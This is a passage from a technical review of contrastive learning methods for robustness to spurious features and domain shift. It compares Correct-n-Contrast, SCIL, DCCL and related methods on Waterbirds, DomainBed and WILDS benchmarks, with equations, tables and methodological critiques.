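Qiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning*, give a causal account of this failure. They treat each batch as a small classification task in which every anchor is its own class and the network must assign each positive to the right anchor. Training on many batches is then training on many tasks, which they offer as a reason why these representations transfer to new tasks at all. In their model, the anchor $x^{\text{label}}$ and an unobserved variable $s$, such as background or style, together generate the positive:

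$$x^+ = F(s, x^{\text{label}}) + \epsilon.$$

The relation between $s$ and the anchor can change from batch to batch, but whenever $s$ carries information about the right anchor, the best predictor uses it. Suppose there are two candidates, and the background points to the right one with probability $p$. If the features are normally distributed, the log-odds of the best predictor are

$$2a + \log\frac{p\,e^{b} + (1-p)\,e^{-b}}{p\,e^{-b} + (1-p)\,e^{b}},$$

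where $a$ is the evidence from the stable feature and $b$ the evidence from the background. At $p = 0.5$ the second term is zero and the background has no influence. At $p = 0.9$ a clear background can multiply the odds by up to 9.

Their remedy is to build batches in which $s$ and the anchor are independent, which they call a post-intervention distribution:

$$p(x^+, x^{\text{label}}, s) = p(x^+ \mid x^{\text{label}}, s)\,p(x^{\text{label}})\,p(s).$$

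The "label" here is the anchor image, not the species. For the cow on grass, a suitable batch would contain the camel on grass and neither photograph on sand. Every image then has the same background, so only the animal helps to find the right partner.

Qiang and colleagues prove that a predictor trained on such batches has the lowest worst-case loss over all environments. They show that it does at least as well as guessing in every environment, and they assume that the environments vary enough that any predictor trained on correlated data does worse than guessing in at least one.

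Building the batches takes three steps and requires no labels:

1. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, estimates $s$ for each pair.
2. For each pair, the program computes how probable every anchor in the dataset would be given that $s$. This list of probabilities is called the propensity score.
3. The program picks one pair at random and fills the batch with the pairs whose scores are closest to it.

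The rest of the training stays the same. The matching takes a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the dataset's size. It also depends on the autoencoder having found the right variable, and Qiang and colleagues acknowledge that they identify $s$ only under an assumption about the form of its distribution. If the estimate of $s$ included the species, a matched batch would contain only cows, and training would not push the network to encode the features that distinguish cows from other animals.

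They tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds in which 95% of training images show the bird on its usual background. The standard measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background. The matched batches raised SimCLR's worst-group accuracy from 19.2% to 24.9% and its average accuracy from 76.2% to 78.0%. On coloured digits whose colours are reversed at test time, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 23.5%. The autoencoder alone does not explain such gains. On ordinary image classification, starting SimCLR from the autoencoder's weights reduced accuracy from 70.2% to 68.7%, while the matched batches raised it to 73.3%.

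Still, 24.9% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. The theorem doesn't rule out such a low score, because it concerns matching an image to its anchor. A classifier that later learns bird types from correlated examples can use any background information left in the representation.

### Pairs that a biased model gets wrong

Supervised contrastive learning uses class labels to choose pairs more directly, treating all images of the same class as positives and all others as negatives. On Waterbirds, however, most same-class pairs share a background and most different-class pairs don't, so a network can get a fairly low loss by encoding the background. The method's worst-group accuracy was 62.3%, no better than ERM's 62.6%.

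Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-n-Contrast*, select the informative pairs with the help of a model that has learned the spurious correlation. They first train a classifier with ERM, using early stopping or strong regularisation so that it doesn't simply memorise the labels. Its predictions then serve as a stand-in for the background. For each anchor, the program draws

- positives with the same class but a different prediction, and
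- negatives with a different class but the same prediction.

In the example, the first model would call anything on grass a cow and anything on sand a camel. For the cow on grass, the positive is the cow on sand and the negative is the camel on grass. The camel on sand isn't used, because it differs from the anchor in both respects. (Some methods for graphs also have an assistant model choose the pairs.)

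A second network then trains on the combined loss

$$\lambda\left[-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{e^{s_m^+/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s_j^+/\tau}+\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{s_n^-/\tau}}\right] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}},$$

where $s_m^+$ and $s_n^-$ are the anchor's similarities to its $M$ positives and $N$ negatives, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}$ is the ordinary classification loss.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Group DRO, the comparison in the last column, minimises the loss on the worst group and requires a group label for each training example.

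| Task | Spurious feature | ERM | Correct-n-Contrast | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in five classes | Colour | 0.0 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 62.6 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| Hair colour of celebrities | Gender | 47.7 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| Toxic online comments | Mention of a demographic group | 58.6 | 68.9 | 69.8 |

Correct-n-Contrast comes within about 1.5 points of Group DRO on every task without using group labels. Its average accuracy is lower than ERM's on three of the four tasks, by 6.4 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on the comments. On the comments it also does slightly worse than JTT, which scored 69.3%. JTT is a simpler method that trains more often on the examples the first model got wrong.

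The pairing rule works better when it chooses negatives by both class and the first model's prediction. When Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues kept the positives the same but chose negatives only by class, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 82.2%. When they chose negatives only by the first model's prediction, it was 86.1%.

They also prove a bound that explains why these positives help. Within a class, the gap between the loss of the worst group and the average loss is at most

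$$B\,C_1\,\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}} + \max_g\, C_2\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k/\delta)}{n_g}}.$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}$ is the average distance between examples of the class from two different groups, for the pair of groups where that average is largest. Using the worst pair keeps a rare group from being averaged out, as it can be in the ordinary alignment loss. $B$ limits the size of the classifier's weights, $C_1$ limits how fast the loss changes, $C_2$ is the largest possible loss, $k$ is the number of groups in the class, $n_g$ is the size of a group, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The guarantee is much weaker when groups are small. With two groups, $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 examples in the smaller group, the second term alone is 54% of the largest possible loss.

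A small distance between groups is not enough, however. On Waterbirds, training on this distance directly, without negatives, reduced it to about a third of its value under the contrastive loss. But the representation contained much more information about the background, and worst-group accuracy dropped from 88.5% to 82.3%. (The printed table appears to have the two accuracy columns swapped, since it puts the average below the worst group.) The negatives force the network to separate a waterbird from a landbird when both are on water.

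The method also depends on how well the first model's predictions track the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, they matched the background 94.7% of the time. On the coloured digits, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues used the true colours in place of predictions, then replaced each with a random colour with probability 0.25. The method's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2%, while JTT's fell further, from 78.4% to 43.6%.

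### A penalty on matches within an environment

If the data come with environment labels, a biased first model is unnecessary. Makino, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations*, use both class and environment labels in a method called SCIL. It learns a representation $z_c$ for the task and an auxiliary one, $z_s$, for the environment, by minimising

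$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(z_c) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{env}}(z_s) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(z_c).$$

The first term is supervised contrastive learning with the class as the label. For the cow on grass, it pulls in the cow on sand and pushes away both camels. The second term does the same with the environment as the label, so in $z_s$ it pulls the cow on grass towards the camel on grass. (In some experiments the label for $z_s$ is the combination of class and environment.)

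The third term acts on $z_c$ and compares matches within an environment to matches across environments:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \left|\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j \in \text{same}} \ell_{ij} - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j \in \text{other}} \ell_{ij}\right|,$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $\ell_{ij}$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $j$ as a match for $i$. If images on grass match each other much better than they match images on sand, the two sums differ and the penalty is large.

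The penalty doesn't correspond exactly to invariance. Both sums are divided by $B$ rather than by their own number of terms, so they balance at equal match strength only if the two groups are the same size. With three equally common hospitals, about twice as many images come from other hospitals as from the anchor's own. The penalty is then zero when, for example, the average $\ell_{ij}$ is −8 within the hospital and −4 across hospitals, so images match better across hospitals than within them. Even with equal groups, the penalty compares only averages, and Makino and colleagues state that it does not make the representation independent of the environment.

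SCIL was tested on digits that are coloured according to their environment in training but white in the test set, and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals used for tumour detection. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 192 increased test accuracy from 25.5% to 82.9% on the digits and from 61.9% to 72.7% on images from a hospital not seen in training. ERM scored 37.8% on the digits and 65.8% on Camelyon17, but the Camelyon17 figure comes from a public leaderboard with a different set-up.

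These gains are hard to obtain in practice because Makino and colleagues chose $\alpha = 192$ after looking at the test results. Accuracy on the training environments falls as $\alpha$ rises, so tuning $\alpha$ on those environments leads to $\alpha = 0$, which does worse than ERM on both datasets. The auxiliary representation may not be needed, since training $z_c$ alone produced the same tradeoff.

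No value of $\alpha$ improved accuracy on the unseen domain in PACS or in VLCS, a collection of photographs from several sources. In both datasets, models that do better on the training domains also tend to do better on new domains, so there is less of a harmful shortcut to remove. Forcing same-class images from very different domains together can also do damage. PCL avoids this by pulling each image towards a learned representative of its class, and other methods anchor cross-domain positives to a pre-trained model.

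### A lower temperature for the anchor's own domain

Many datasets record which domain each example came from but have few class labels. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (Lewis, Picard and colleagues, 2026) keeps SimCLR's positive pairs and changes only the weights of the negatives. It gives more weight to negatives from the anchor's own domain, because the model can't use domain differences to tell them from the anchor.

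Their method trains a classifier to predict the domain from the current representation, without letting that classifier's loss alter the encoder. The classifier gives a probability $w_{ij}$ that anchor $i$ and negative $j$ come from the same domain, which sets the temperature for that pair:

$$\tau_{ij} = \max\!\left(\tau_\alpha + \tau_\beta\left(\tfrac{1}{N_D} - w_{ij}\right),\; \tau_{\min}\right).$$

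Here $N_D$ is the number of domains, $\tau_\alpha$ is the baseline temperature, and $\tau_\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The positive pair uses $\tau_\alpha$. With two domains and $\tau_\alpha = \tau_\beta = 0.5$, a negative that is certainly from the same domain gets a temperature of 0.25, and one that is certainly from the other domain gets 0.75. If the representation no longer reveals the domain, every $w_{ij}$ is one half and the loss becomes ordinary InfoNCE.

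With a separate temperature for each pair, the push on a negative becomes proportional to $e^{s_{ij}/\tau_{ij}}/\tau_{ij}$, where $s_{ij}$ is its similarity to the anchor. At a similarity of 0.6, a same-domain negative gets about 15 times the push of a different-domain one. Below a similarity of about −0.41, the different-domain negative gets the larger push, so the method concentrates on same-domain negatives that are still close to the anchor.

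The task in the experiment was to tell the digit 3 from the digit 5. The training digits were red in one domain and blue in the other, with some variation in shade, and the test digits were green. Lewis and colleagues first did contrastive training without class labels, then trained a linear classifier on 69 labelled images.

| Method | Accuracy, green digits | Accuracy, red and blue digits | Accuracy at telling red from blue |
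|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 78.4 | 88.0 | 68.8 |
| Negatives from the same domain only | 72.8 | 89.6 | 49.6 |
| Domain-weighted temperature | 81.9 | 94.5 | 52.0 |
| SimCLR with random recolouring | 97.8 | 97.6 | 49.0 |

Using only same-domain negatives hides the domain just as well, but with so few labels it does worse on green digits than SimCLR. Lewis and colleagues suggest that negatives from other domains help the network learn about the digits themselves. With all 6,930 labels, same-domain negatives reached 88.6% on green digits, compared with 87.1% for the weighted version in the table. With few labels, random recolouring does far better than any choice of negatives, but it requires knowing in advance that colour will change.

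The method also needs variation within each domain. When all the digits in a domain had exactly the same colour, every version tested had between 47% and 52% accuracy on green digits, which is chance. In one of those versions, a classifier could not tell the two training colours, red and blue, apart from the learned representation, but this invariance did not extend to green. When the shades varied so much that the domains overlapped, accuracy on green digits was above 90%.

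### The four photographs under each rule

The next table shows every rule applied to the cow on grass, at a temperature of 0.5. The weighted version uses the two-domain settings above. For SCIL, the table shows only the environment penalty. The rows are on different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | Pulled in | Pushed away | Species only | Background only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
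| SimCLR | Second view | All three others | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Batch matched on background | Second view | Camel on grass | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Same class | Cow on sand | Both camels | 0.04 | 4.04 | 0.76 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.69 |
| SCIL penalty | (compares grass with sand) | | 0.18 | 2.18 | 1.06 |
| Domain-weighted temperature | Second view | All three others, mainly camel on grass | 0.71 | 2.14 | 0.27 |

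Pairing by class alone works well here because the batch is balanced. It fails on Waterbirds because birds on backgrounds unusual for their class, such as waterbirds on land, are rare there. Correct-n-Contrast succeeds by selecting these examples.

In this example, the domain-weighted temperature heavily penalises an encoder that records only the background, but encoding both features still gives a lower loss than encoding the species alone. This is because the background helps distinguish the anchor from images on sand. If the encoder can mix the two features in any proportion, the loss is lowest when the species accounts for 60% of the representation's squared length and the background for 40%, compared with 50% each for SimCLR.

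### When a class occurs in only one environment

Suppose every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand. The first model in Correct-n-Contrast can then classify every photograph correctly from the background. If it does, the method finds no positives, which are images with the same class as the anchor but a different prediction. It finds no negatives either. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues rule this case out by assuming the training data contain at least one example of each combination of class and spurious feature. A few exceptions can be enough, since only 0.5% of the training images in their coloured-digit dataset broke the correlation.

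When all the images from an environment belong to the same class, SCIL still has pairs to work with, but its terms conflict. The class term pulls together the same images that the penalty pushes apart. For a batch of two cows on grass and two camels on sand, at a temperature of 0.5, mapping all four images to a single point gives a lower loss than separating cows from camels once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.37. Matching batches on background or drawing negatives from the same domain causes a similar problem, because all the negatives for a cow are then other cows.

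If "cow" and "on grass" describe exactly the same training images, no choice of pairs from those images can teach the network to separate the animal from the background. If camels also appear on grass, negative pairs can teach the network to distinguish the two animals there. But a classifier that predicts "cow" only when it detects both a cow and grass would still fit all the training data, and it would misclassify every cow on sand. Ruling out that classifier requires information from outside the dataset, such as an augmentation that replaces the background.

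## Do contrastive methods beat ordinary training on unseen image domains?

The best contrastive methods beat ERM by several points on the standard image benchmarks. Much of that lead comes from averaging the network's weights and preserving the features it learned in pre-training, and an ordinary contrastive loss can lower accuracy. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested each of these separately in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*. As in most work on these benchmarks, they took a network pre-trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet, fine-tuned it (continued its training) on the training domains, and tested it on the held-out one.

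### An optimal loss and 0% accuracy

Wei and colleagues first give a two-dimensional example. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the training domain, $X_1$ is uniform between 1.25 and 1.75 for class 1 and between −1.75 and −1.25 for class −1. A second variable, $X_2$, is uniform between 0.25 and 0.75, again with the sign of the label. The encoder places each example on a circle at the angle

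$$\theta(x) = (x_1 - \operatorname{sgn}(x_1))\,\pi.$$

(The printed formula uses the label instead of the sign of $x_1$. An encoder doesn't know the label of a new example, but here the two are equal.)

Class 1 maps to angles between 45° and 135° and class −1 to angles between −135° and −45°, so a classifier that separates the upper half of the circle from the lower half makes no errors. If the augmentation changes only $X_2$, both views of an example map to the same point, so alignment is perfect.

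Suppose that in a second domain $X_1$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75 for class 1, and between −0.75 and −0.25 for class −1. An example of class 1 with $x_1 = 0.5$ lands at −90°, in the middle of the arc for class −1. All the other examples also land in the wrong half, so accuracy is 0%, as Wei and colleagues report.

They describe this encoder as optimal, but its two arcs cover only half the circle. Stretching each to a half-circle covers the whole circle and lowers the loss to its minimum. The stretched encoder then scores 0% on a domain where $X_1$ lies between 0.75 and 1.25 times the label. Other encoders reach the same minimum and classify that domain correctly, so the example shows that a minimal loss doesn't guarantee transfer. It doesn't show that training will fail.

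Stronger augmentation can rule out the bad encoder. Suppose it also multiplies $X_1$ by a random number between 0.1 and 1. A training example at 1.5 then has some views near 0.5, inside the second domain, and perfect alignment requires the same representation for all the example's views. The encoder can then use only the sign of $X_1$, and accuracy is 100% in both domains. A multiplier between 0.9 and 1 would not help, because no view would reach the second domain.

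### Connections within a class

The stronger augmentation connects the two domains within each class. In Zhang, Wang and Wang's overlap graph, an edge joins two images that share an augmented view. Wei and colleagues use an earlier version of that theory, in which all images of a class have the same representation if every class's graph is connected and alignment is perfect. They acknowledge that real domains won't meet both conditions.

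Ordinary augmentations tend to connect images that share a domain rather than a class. Two crops of a sketch are both sketches, so a network can match them partly by drawing style. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Promoting Semantic Connectivity* that this is why plain contrastive learning fails on unlabelled images from several domains. In their experiments, images were strongly connected within a domain but weakly connected within a class.

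To measure connectivity in a trained network, Wei and colleagues link any two images of a class whose representations are closer than some threshold. They find the smallest threshold $t$ that connects the whole class and compute

$$\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between pairs. A lower value means better connectivity. On Office-Home the value was 0.49 for the pre-trained network and 2.85 after fine-tuning with ERM. On three other datasets it rose from between 0.46 and 0.63 to between 1.37 and 3.31.

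This suggests that fine-tuning damages something useful, but the measure is crude. A single outlying image can determine $t$. The measure also ignores the distance to other classes, so a network that mixed all the classes together could still get a good value.

### Adding the components one at a time

The method that Wei and colleagues propose, DCCL (domain-connecting contrastive learning), adds three components to the classification loss:

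- The positive for an image is an augmented view of any image of the same class, from any domain, and the augmentation distorts colours more than usual. For a photograph of a chair, the positive might be a clip-art chair.
- Half the time, the positive is instead a representation of the same image from a frozen copy of the pre-trained network. They call this anchoring.
- A small extra network has to reconstruct the frozen copy's features from those of the network being fine-tuned.

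The table gives average accuracy over the four held-out domains of Office-Home.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM | 67.6 |
| Baseline: ERM with weight averaging | 70.6 |
| Baseline + ordinary contrastive loss (SimCLR) | 68.9 |
| Baseline + cross-domain positives and strong augmentation | 71.8 |
| Baseline + anchoring | 72.3 |
| Baseline + reconstruction | 72.0 |
| Baseline + anchoring and reconstruction | 73.1 |
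| Baseline + all three components | 73.5 |
| The same with standard augmentation | 73.0 |

The baseline of 70.6% is higher than ERM's score because it includes SWAD, a method that averages the network's weights over many training steps. The baseline's scores match those listed for SWAD in all four domains, and Wei's published code builds on SWAD.

Adding SimCLR's loss to the baseline lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Most of the drop was on clip art, where accuracy fell from 57.7% to 51.4%, while accuracy on product images rose slightly. MoCo, which also uses negative pairs, scored 69.7%. BYOL and SwAV, which align views without negative pairs, did better. BYOL scored 70.7%, and SwAV, which matches views through clusters, scored 71.5%.

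Negatives from the anchor's own class may be part of the problem. Alvandi and Rezaei show that such negatives keep the contrastive loss above a floor that rises with the probability that a negative shares the anchor's class. With 65 equally common classes, that probability is only about 1.5%, but at a low temperature the loss pushes hardest on the negatives most similar to the anchor, which are often from the same class.

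Pairing images across domains helps. Wei and colleagues got 70.4% accuracy when they drew positives only from the anchor's own domain, 71.8% when they drew them from any domain, and 71.9% when they drew them only from other domains.

The stronger augmentation, which raised accuracy on the toy example from 0% to 100%, adds only half a point here, and it lowers ERM's accuracy from 67.6% to 66.8%. The stronger augmentation only distorts colours more, which can't turn a photograph of a chair into clip art.

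### How much of the gain is contrastive?

The full method is 5.9 points above ERM. Weight averaging accounts for 3.0 points, and anchoring with reconstruction for 2.5. Cross-domain positives and strong augmentation contribute 0.4 when added last but 1.2 when added first, because the components partly overlap. The uncertainty reported for the full method's average is 0.2, so the order of the smaller contributions isn't certain.

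Anchoring also uses a contrastive loss, but its benefit seems to come from preserving the pre-trained features, whichever loss is used. Anchoring alone scores 72.3%, and MIRO, which preserves the features with a penalty based on mutual information, scores 72.4%. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) describes another alternative to unrestricted fine-tuning that doesn't use contrastive pairs. It updates only selected parameters, using the ordinary classification loss.

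Three further experiments by Wei and colleagues also point to the pre-trained features. The first compares DCCL with PCL, a contrastive method that does not anchor to the pre-trained network, for different kinds of pre-training:

| Network | Pre-training data | PCL | DCCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 65.0 | 67.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 71.6 | 73.5 |
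| RegNet | Instagram, 3.6 billion images | 73.2 | 82.5 |
| ViT | CLIP, 400 million images | 75.5 | 78.9 |

The advantage is larger with the two bigger collections, which probably include drawings and clip art. If so, the network was already trained on images like those in the held-out domain before fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuning data excludes that domain.

In the second experiment, they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 but anchored it to the better features of the larger ResNet-50 instead of its own. Accuracy dropped from 67.5% to 62.6%, about the same as the 62.1% for weight averaging alone.

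The third reduced the number of labels. With 5% of the training labels, DCCL scored 57.5%, MIRO 53.2% and ERM 41.2%. DCCL's lead over ERM was 16.3 points, compared with 5.9 with all the labels. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning on a few images easily overwrites useful features.

### Five benchmarks

Earlier contrastive methods gained less. Kim, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SelfReg*, removed negative pairs altogether, because training is often unstable unless a batch happens to contain useful ones. For each image's representation $z_i$, their method picks a random image of the same class from the batch, with representation $z_j$, and minimises

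$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|z_i - g(z_j)\|^2,$$

where $g$ is a small network that helps to prevent collapse. A second term replaces $g(z_j)$ with a random mixture of two transformed representations from the same class. The classification loss stays in place throughout, and the method shrinks the other terms once that loss falls below 1, so that they don't dominate training.

In their own tests on PACS with a ResNet-18, average accuracy rose from 81.1% to 83.6% over 20 runs per domain. Accuracy on sketches rose the most, from 73.3% to 77.5%.

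Yao, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that supervised contrastive learning was not effective in domain generalisation, so their method, *PCL*, pairs each image with a learned class representative, or proxy, instead of with another image. On Office-Home, PCL reached 71.6%, while Wei and colleagues reached 71.8% with cross-domain positives and strong augmentation, so the evidence there doesn't favour either kind of pair.

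The next table gives the scores that Wei and colleagues list for a ResNet-50, with averages computed from them. TerraIncognita contains camera-trap photographs of animals at four locations, and DomainNet has about 587,000 images of 345 classes in six domains.

| Dataset | ERM | SelfReg | PCL | SWAD | MIRO | DCCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.2 | 85.6 | 88.7 | 88.1 | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| VLCS | 77.3 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
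| Office-Home | 67.6 | 67.9 | 71.6 | 70.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.8 | 47.0 | 52.1 | 50.0 | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| DomainNet | 44.0 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 46.5 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
| Average | 64.2 | 64.2 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 68.1 | 68.8 |

SelfReg matches ERM on average, with gains on three datasets and losses on the two largest. SWAD, which has no contrastive loss, scores 2.7 points above ERM. DCCL scores highest on every dataset, but its lead over the next-best method is 0.4 to 1.1 points.

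Wei and colleagues suggest that DCCL gains more over ERM where fine-tuning with ERM has damaged connectivity more. The results on PACS and Office-Home fit this, but those on VLCS do not. ERM multiplied the connectivity value by 3.9 on VLCS and 2.5 on PACS, yet DCCL's gain over ERM was 2.7 points on VLCS and 4.9 on PACS.

Most of the scores for the other methods come from their original papers, so different groups tuned those methods with different amounts of effort. The PCL score on DomainNet instead comes from a rerun by Wei and colleagues, whose result clearly differed from the published one.

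### Fair tuning

Differences in tuning can be as large as the gains in the table. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz showed this in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced the DomainBed benchmark. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven datasets, with 20 random settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the study three times. No method clearly beat ERM. Their ERM also beat the best earlier results they had found, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They used standard augmentation and a larger network than most earlier work.

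They also compared three rules for choosing among the trained models:

| Choose the model with the best accuracy on | ERM's average over seven datasets |
|---|---|
| Validation images from the training domains | 67.0 |
| Training domains held out one at a time | 63.8 |
| Validation images from the test domain | 68.9 |

The choice of rule changed ERM's average by 5.1 points. DCCL beat ERM by an average of 4.6 points, although on a different set of datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept the third rule as a valid benchmark because it uses data from the test domain. They argue that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

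Wei and colleagues follow the first rule, but other papers vary. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses validation data from the test domain. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports results under both the first and third rules, but searches only five settings per method to save computation. It defends the third rule by arguing that practitioners would rarely deploy a model without checking it on some target data. That is a reasonable description of practice, but anyone with labelled target data could also train on it. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) is stricter and uses one configuration, chosen on PACS, for every dataset.

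The comparison also depends on how much of the network is trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proposes a method that beat ERM on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home when the pre-trained network stayed frozen. When the whole network was fine-tuned and photographs were the held-out domain of PACS, the method scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. The method isn't presented as contrastive, and photographs are the easiest domain in PACS, but the result shows that an advantage on frozen features may disappear with full fine-tuning.

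### Hospitals and camera traps

Wei and colleagues tested DCCL on two datasets from WILDS, a collection with shifts that occur in real use. They started from a pre-trained ResNet-50. The first dataset is Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task. The second is iWildCam, which has photographs from 323 camera-trap locations, sorted into 182 classes, including one for photographs with no animal. The iWildCam results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

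| Test | ERM | PCL | DCCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, average accuracy | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.7 |
| Camelyon17, worst accuracy | 68.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| iWildCam, F1 score | 31.3 | 30.2 | 32.7 |

Contrastive pre-training on unlabelled images, which can include images from the target domain, also helped much more on Camelyon17 than on iWildCam. *Towards Precision Photometric Type Ia Supernova Cosmology with Machine Learning* (2024), a thesis that also includes experiments on WILDS, reports that it raised accuracy on the new Camelyon17 hospital from 65.2% to 91.4%, but raised the F1 score on new iWildCam locations only from 30.4 to 31.2. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023) likewise reports only a slight improvement over ordinary classification training on new iWildCam locations.

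The gain on Camelyon17 depends heavily on the version of ERM used for comparison. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), ERM scored 70.8% without augmentation and 82.0% with it. Augmentation alone added 11.2 points, more than the 6.9 points by which SCIL exceeded its ERM baseline. Makino and colleagues trained SCIL from random weights and without augmentation.

Camelyon17 probably responds so well because its hospitals differ in how they stain tissue, and colour augmentation can imitate much of that difference. Makino and colleagues also cite evidence that, on Camelyon17, models with higher accuracy on the training hospitals tend to do worse on new ones, which suggests that the models learn a harmful shortcut that a method could remove. They describe this as an exception, citing a study of 172 datasets in which accuracy on familiar and new data often rose together.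 Camera-trap locations differ in vegetation, viewpoint and the mix of species, and cropping or recolouring a photograph changes little of that.

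## Do representations need to be invariant in order to transfer?

A representation can transfer to a new domain even if it still reveals which domain each example came from. The domains can stay far apart as long as the same class boundary works in both. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Connect, Not Collapse* for unsupervised domain adaptation, which uses labelled examples from a source domain and unlabelled ones from the target.

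Many methods for that problem try to make the two domains indistinguishable. DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks), for example, trains one network to predict the domain from the representation and trains the encoder to prevent this. If the encoder succeeds, the representation has the same distribution in both domains, which differs from the invariance that Arjovsky and colleagues defined. Shen and colleagues used a simpler method, pre-training a network contrastively on unlabelled images from both domains, with no penalty on domain differences, and then fine-tuning it on the labelled source images.

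### Four images and three features

Their smallest example has four images: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. Only the sketches have labels. Strong augmentation can make any of these look like another. A tight crop can hide whether an image shows a clock or a butterfly, and removing colour can make a photo resemble a sketch. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a view of an image looks like

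- the image itself with probability 0.60,
- the same class in the other domain with probability 0.15,
- the other class in the same domain with probability 0.20, and
- the other class in the other domain with probability 0.05.

The augmentation graph has the four images as nodes, and the weight of an edge is the probability of drawing its two ends as a positive pair. For the clock sketch and the clock photo, adding up the four possible originals gives

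$$\alpha = \tfrac14(0.60\cdot0.15 + 0.15\cdot0.60 + 0.20\cdot0.05 + 0.05\cdot0.20) = 0.050.$$

Similarly, the connection weight is $\beta = 0.064$ between images of different classes in the same domain, $\gamma = 0.030$ between images that differ in both class and domain, and $\rho = 0.106$ between an image and itself.

Shen and colleagues analyse a contrastive loss that they can minimise exactly,

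$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)^\top f(x'))^2\right],$$

where $x^+$ is the positive partner of $x$ and $x'$ is a random image. The best features are the eigenvectors of the matrix of edge weights with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector here is a way of dividing the four images into two groups, apart from one that is constant:

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue | Value here |
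|---|---|---|
| Constant | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ | 0.250 |
| Sketches against photos | $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma$ | 0.090 |
| Clocks against butterflies | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ | 0.063 |
| Clock sketch and butterfly photo against the other two | $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta$ | 0.023 |

A network with three features drops the last row whenever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both larger than $\gamma$, meaning that augmentation is less likely to change the class and domain together than to change either one alone. Up to a rotation, the representations are then (1, 0.6, 0.5) for the clock sketch, (1, 0.6, −0.5) for the butterfly sketch, (1, −0.6, 0.5) for the clock photo and (1, −0.6, −0.5) for the butterfly photo.

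The two sketches differ only in the third number, so the classifier that separates them with the widest margin uses only that number, and it labels both photos correctly. The domain can be read perfectly from the second number, and the domains are further apart than the classes. Still, one classifier is optimal in both domains, so the representation is invariant in the sense of Arjovsky and colleagues.

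The result depends on both the condition and the number of features. If augmentation changed only the domain with probability 0.05 and both class and domain with probability 0.15, the network would learn the feature in the last row of the table instead of the one that separates clocks from butterflies. The classifier would still separate the sketches perfectly, but it would mislabel both photos. With the original probabilities but only two features, the network would keep the constant and domain features and lose the class feature.

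Shen and colleagues extend the argument to random graphs with many images per class and domain. With high probability, the target error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of images, and a second linear classifier can identify the domain from the same representation. They acknowledge that such graphs may be unrealistic, and cite a follow-up by HaoChen and colleagues that needs only $\alpha > \gamma$, meaning that an image connects more strongly to its own class in the other domain than to other classes there. This condition can hold even when both connections are weak, because it only compares them.

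### Domains that stay easy to tell apart

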